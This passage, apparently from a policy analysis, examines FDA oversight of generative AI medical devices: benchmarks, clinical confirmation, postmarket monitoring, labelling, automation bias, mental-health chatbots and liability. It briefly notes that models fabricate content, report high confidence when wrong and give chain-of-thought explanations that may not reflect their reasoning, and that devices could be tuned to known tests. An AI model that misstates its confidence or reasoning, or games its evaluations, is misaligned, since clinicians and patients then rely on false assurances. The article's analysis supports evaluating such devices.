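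The Class III presumption would put the burden of uncertainty on the manufacturer, but it infers high risk from the technology, so a low-risk information app might face the same demands as software that diagnoses cancer. The committee preferred to match the evidence to the device's risk. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* reports that the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that existing regulations were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought premarket evaluation needed significant adaptation.

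### Testing a device somewhat like a doctor

The 2026 discussion paper combines the two kinds of evidence. The FDA describes its approach as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Just as doctors pass exams and then practise under supervision, a device would go through benchmarking and then what the agency calls clinical confirmation.

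WSGR explains that the benchmarks would test whether a device avoids dangerous behaviour (safety), can do its intended task (clinical proficiency), and can still do it across the range of conditions it is likely to encounter (generalisability). Agentic devices, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, would need further tests. Manufacturers could use published benchmarks or tests of their own.

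Clinical confirmation could take five forms:

- retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on inputs from past patients
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a live clinic but its output does not affect care
- standardised patient interactions, which normally use actors with scripted symptoms
- clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's output
- prospective studies, which recruit patients and follow them as they receive care

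Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes these tests as increasing in rigour, but they also measure different things. Shadow deployment shows how a device handles real patients' data, but not whether a doctor would rely on a wrong answer, because no doctor acts on it. A trained actor playing a patient can reveal that a chatbot fails to ask about chest pain, but may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would. The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study.

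The agency also asks what to compare a device with. WSGR lists a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of clinicians in ordinary practice. Another option is the care patients would probably get without the device, which might be a delayed specialist review or no care. The choice of comparison could matter more than the choice of study. A device that misses one case in ten may look poor compared with a specialist but very good if the alternative is a six-month wait. The FDA suggests that for some uses, the study should measure the human and the AI as a team.

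Lenz, a device regulation expert, thinks the two stages are essentially verification and validation under new names. In device engineering, verification checks that a product meets its specifications, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. Her more serious objection is about acceptance criteria, the results a manufacturer commits in advance to achieving in a test. These should come from the design requirements. The FDA acknowledges that generative devices produce varied outputs, but the paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for such devices. Lenz says this question should arguably come before the discussion of risk and assessment methods.

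The illustration shows why she is probably right. If the manufacturer requires fewer than one serious fabrication in 1,000 summaries, at 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000 clean cases, so 300 are too few. Without a requirement, there is no way to judge whether 300 clean cases are enough. The FDA did not ask the committee for thresholds in 2024, and two years later it is asking the public how to choose endpoints and sample sizes.

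The paper has received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency", which the business group thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. The group wants tests of the specific tasks a device has to perform, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The objection is reasonable because an examiner can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions correctly also has many simpler skills, and that assumption may fail for a model. The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be sufficient evidence.

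Health care providers are more concerned about who will do the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's interest in site-specific validation, since a developer cannot easily test a device in every hospital's workflow. The FDA is considering a role for independent third parties, which could, for example, keep test cases secret so that manufacturers cannot tune their devices to them.

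### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

Since premarket tests can't exclude rare errors at a reasonable cost, the FDA is considering whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA staff told the committee in 2024 that existing guidance already lets the agency consider postmarket data as a way to address uncertainty about benefits and risks. Lenz says that in her firm's experience the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade.

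The 2026 paper lists three monitoring methods. A manufacturer could rerun its benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The manufacturer could also watch for drift, a gradual change in patients or data that makes a device less accurate. The FDA asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could help and how to evaluate them. Badano raised the same problem with automated graders.

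Monitoring has a statistical advantage because a device in wide use produces far more cases than any manufacturer could afford to collect beforehand. But patients are exposed to the errors in the meantime. Suppose 1% of the summariser's outputs contain a serious fabrication, and clinicians review a random 1% of all outputs. On average, the device will have produced 10,000 summaries, about 100 of them with serious fabrications, by the time a reviewer sees the first fabrication. The committee suggested an interim deployment phase before large-scale use, which would limit this exposure.

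Relaxing premarket demands in exchange for monitoring also depends on manufacturers agreeing to the monitoring. The American Hospital Association has suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI devices when the FDA asked about them earlier, preferring existing quality rules and a risk-based approach. If the FDA relaxed its premarket demands and left monitoring largely to manufacturers' discretion, patients would face more risk with little added protection. Public Citizen wanted both stricter review and monitoring.

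The TEMPO pilot already goes further than this trade. Under the exemption that MedTech Dive described, patients use the products before the FDA has completed any premarket review. The pilot could supply evidence from ordinary use, which benchmarks lack, but how much it proves will depend on the design of each study. With a product such as Limbic's AI therapist, patients who get worse may stop taking the calls, and the results from those who remain would make the product look better than it is. Depression and anxiety also often improve without treatment. To show that the device works, the company would need to follow up patients who drop out and compare its patients with similar people who did not use it.

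## What should clinicians and patients be told?

Testing before sale leaves some errors for users to catch, so the FDA asked the committee what clinicians, patients and caregivers need to know. According to the FDA's 24-hour summary, the committee agreed that it "may be important" for users to know when they are using a generative AI device and that the device might not give the same output twice, and for patients to know how it contributed to their care. The committee did not call for these disclosures to be mandatory.

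The committee was somewhat firmer about inputs. A generative device may work from typed notes, images or both, and the committee said that telling users which information the device had drawn on "will be important". That is probably the right priority, because a doctor who learns that the software wrote a summary from the transcript but without the medication list knows what to check, rather than just knowing to be careful.

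Clinicians who know that outputs vary can repeat a request as a limited check. If the second answer contradicts the first, at least one is wrong. Two matching answers prove much less, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

### What a label, a model card and training can convey

The committee suggested labeling the generated output and also mentioned watermarking, which builds a mark into the content to identify it as AI-generated. A label can reach people who have never seen the device, such as a specialist reading a referral letter, if it stays attached when somebody copies the text into a patient's record. But if 2 of 1,000 summaries contain an invented allergy, all 1,000 carry the same label, so it doesn't help anyone find the two with errors.

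A model card can show how well a device performed in testing and for which patients. Elkin proposed one that would document the training datasets and the model's properties, according to the FDA's minutes of the first day. The committee thought a card could help describe a device to the agency, and it also wanted manufacturers to explain safety and performance measures clearly to users. A hospital could use a card to compare products, but a nurse in the middle of a shift is unlikely to read one. The card's figures are also averages over test cases, so they can't show whether the summary the nurse is reading is correct. They may be out of date if the supplier has changed the model.

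The committee discussed training for patients and caregivers as well as clinicians. Training can teach them what a device is for and how it tends to fail. But a doctor who knows that summarisers invent diagnoses still has to check a summary against the transcript or with the patient to find out which diagnoses are real.

The committee also wanted manufacturers to explain how a model reached its output, when that information is available. Parminder Bhatia, an invited speaker, recommended building trust through explainability and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. These steps could increase trust without making the device more trustworthy, because they are generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Links from each statement in a summary to the relevant part of the transcript would be easier to check.

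### The January 2025 draft guidance

The FDA published more detailed recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) on 7 January 2025, less than seven weeks after the meeting. This draft guidance covers AI devices in general, and the timing suggests that staff had written most of it before they heard the committee's advice. It describes transparency as making important information "both accessible and functionally comprehensible", so publishing a technical document that users can't follow would not be enough.

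The draft recommends that manufacturers tell the FDA's reviewers in the submission that the device uses AI and what training its users should have. For users, the agency suggests putting important information in the interface, such as on the screen or in alerts, so that it appears when and where they need it. This would supplement the labelling, which should explain the AI's functions and limitations and how to use the device, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

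The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the appendices give recommended formats for labelling and model cards. One appendix contains an example card, and another shows a card inside a 510(k) summary. The FDA publishes those summaries, so a hospital could read the card before buying the device.

None of this is compulsory. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and the draft's cover page marks it as not for implementation. The agency also asked the public whether the recommendations were adequate for generative AI, what users should be told and how best to tell them, according to Jama Software's *FDA Issues Comprehensive Draft Guidance for Developers of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

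The guidance was still a draft when Gioia Guerrieri of the FDA described it to the committee on 6 November 2025, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Manufacturers should check whether the agency has since finalised it.

### Why people stop checking

The committee observed that generative AI can present information in a way that seems human and intelligent, which could lead users to rely on it too much. Bitterman raised the related problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite reasons to doubt it. Maddox asked how to manage this bias, and Bhatia suggested auditing and monitoring outputs in phases.

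A more accurate device could let more errors reach patients' records. Suppose a summariser invents an allergy in 20 of 10,000 summaries and doctors catch 90% of these errors, so 2 reach the records. A better model invents only 10, but doctors come to trust it and catch only half, so 5 get through. These numbers are hypothetical, but doctors could plausibly become less attentive, because with the better model they would read about 1,000 summaries, on average, for each invented allergy.

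Schlosser's presentation dealt with this problem most directly. He said HCA considered a human in the loop essential, and he gave six principles for designing the arrangement:

- be transparent
- display levels of uncertainty
- encourage the reviewer to participate actively
- provide training
- design for trust calibration, which means getting people to trust the system about as much as it deserves
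- build in ways to give feedback

The FDA's minutes don't explain the principles further. Active participation could mean that a nurse confirms each medication instead of clicking a single "approve" button. Displaying uncertainty could direct attention to the doubtful parts of an output, which a uniform label doesn't do, but only if the device tends to report more uncertainty when it is wrong. At the committee's November 2025 meeting, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker warned that models can fail to detect an incorrect or impossible question and still report high confidence. An invented allergy marked as highly certain might get less scrutiny than an unmarked one.

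Schlosser's example was HCA's nurse handover tool, which he said was not a medical device. Users rated its output for factuality, coverage, organisation, conciseness and helpfulness, and HCA used the ratings to improve the tool. Factuality and coverage matter most for safety, because failures in them mean false or missing information. The nurse finishing a shift can usually judge both better than the nurse starting one, who may not have met the patient. This is a company's account of its own practice, and the minutes do not include the number of errors the nurses caught.

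The committee said that keeping a human in the loop, with sufficient training, is essential to safety, but that training clinicians, while important, is "not necessarily sufficient". A well-trained reviewer may still have too little time or have stopped expecting mistakes. The committee therefore wanted manufacturers to monitor devices after sale for how effectively people and devices work together, and it discussed tracking clinicians' corrections.

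However, fewer corrections could mean that the device has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking. A manufacturer could tell which by planting known errors in test summaries and counting how many clinicians find under a realistic workload. Running the same test with and without a label would show whether the label changes how many they find.

### Devices that patients use alone

When Kukafka asked how to train clinicians and patients, Schlosser replied that training patients was much more difficult, especially in diverse populations with different levels of understanding. The committee considered digital health literacy essential for patients, particularly for health equity, and noted that devices for patients or caregivers may need to come with additional information. In their background paper, FDA staff wrote that they expected devices that deliver care directly to patients, with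 little or no professional oversight, to need new kinds of evidence.

The committee returned to this problem on 6 November 2025, at a meeting on generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. The patient in the scenario has consistently refused a doctor's recommendations to see a therapist and uses the chatbot at home.

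According to the FDA's own summary of that meeting, the committee agreed that the product should clearly indicate that the AI is not a human therapist. This is stronger than the "may be important" of 2024, though it concerns one risky kind of product. The committee also discussed labelling that would cover:

- the intended use, the limitations and who can prescribe the device
- warnings about overuse, and information for a crisis
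- how the company uses and protects the patient's data
- where the study data came from and how the company showed that the device works

Several members thought information about the foundation model could be useful too. Little of this information would help a patient during a conversation that is going wrong, and the committee discussed other protections for those moments. A health professional would evaluate the patient before prescribing the chatbot and agree on a plan for worsening symptoms. The app could include a one-tap button for further support, such as emergency services, and automated reminders of what the device is for.

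Speakers disagreed about how much reminders can achieve. Bhatt asked Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, whether telling users that a chatbot isn't human keeps them from treating it as a person. Jacobson said Therabot is designed to signal continuously that it is a tool. Maddox thought automation bias was too strong for reminders alone to overcome, and that regulators might have to restrict what such systems do. Jacobson agreed that users would form a bond with mental health tools, but he thought a well-designed system could direct that bond towards treatment rather than companionship. At the public hearing, Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, doubted that patients who avoid therapy, as the FDA's imaginary patient does, would heed warnings.

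Maddox and Zuckerman are probably right. A reminder corrects a false belief, but people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is software. Therabot is only limited evidence against Maddox and Zuckerman's view. Jacobson reported strong improvements in symptoms in a randomised trial, but his team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary, so the trial can't show that the chatbot's signals would keep an unsupervised patient safe.

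The committee became more worried when the FDA described a hypothetical in which the chatbot was sold without a prescription. Members were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and they wanted the device to confirm that the patient had a diagnosis. A label can't confirm this, because someone who has never seen a doctor may not know whether "mild depression" describes their condition or whether a physical illness is causing the symptoms. For children and adolescents, the committee thought educating families and practitioners could be particularly important, and it strongly opposed use without a clinician.

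### Who is responsible for an error

In 2024 the committee highlighted "shared responsibility" among manufacturers, the health systems that deploy generative AI devices and the professionals who use them. The FDA's summary does not record how the committee would divide that responsibility. Provider groups were more specific in their October 2026 comments on the discussion paper, where they said they want developers to be held responsible for safety and performance, Vaidya reported. The American Medical Association has said it will keep advocating for limits on physicians' liability when they use AI, according to Imaging Technology News.

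This position has merit, although it benefits doctors and hospitals. A doctor sees one output at a time and cannot estimate a device's error rate from a few dozen patients. The argument is weaker for problems that arise after a hospital installs the device, because the developer doesn't decide how many summaries a doctor has to check in an hour or whether a new nurse gets any training.

The dispute also mixes the question of who must satisfy the FDA with the question of who should pay when a patient is harmed. The device's manufacturer must satisfy the FDA, even with a master file from the foundation model's developer (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

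The second question caused more difficulty at the November 2025 meeting. A Dr Clarkson said it was unclear whether responsibility would fall on developers, clinicians or patients. Jacobson thought developers should bear most of it when a tool directly causes harm, though misuse by others complicates this. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said the organisations deploying these tools usually carry the liability at present, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. He suggested using actuarial models to assess the risk, and indemnification, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen worried that FDA authorisation could protect companies by making it harder for injured patients to seek compensation.

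Disclosure can shift responsibility as well as inform people. A manufacturer that attaches "verify before use" to every summary may later argue that the doctor should have caught the error. That argument is reasonable if the doctor had the transcript and enough time to read it. It is less reasonable if the device's main benefit is saving the doctor from reading the transcript, because verifying the summary would require reading it.

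Human review has a similar capacity problem. At the same meeting, a Dr Liran asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement with too few staff. At Chase Chick's company, Gray Sky AI, licensed counsellors step in when a conversation raises concerns. Chick said regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold licence holders accountable when they cannot meet their responsibilities. Without the staffing rule, clinicians would be answerable for a workload their employer had set.
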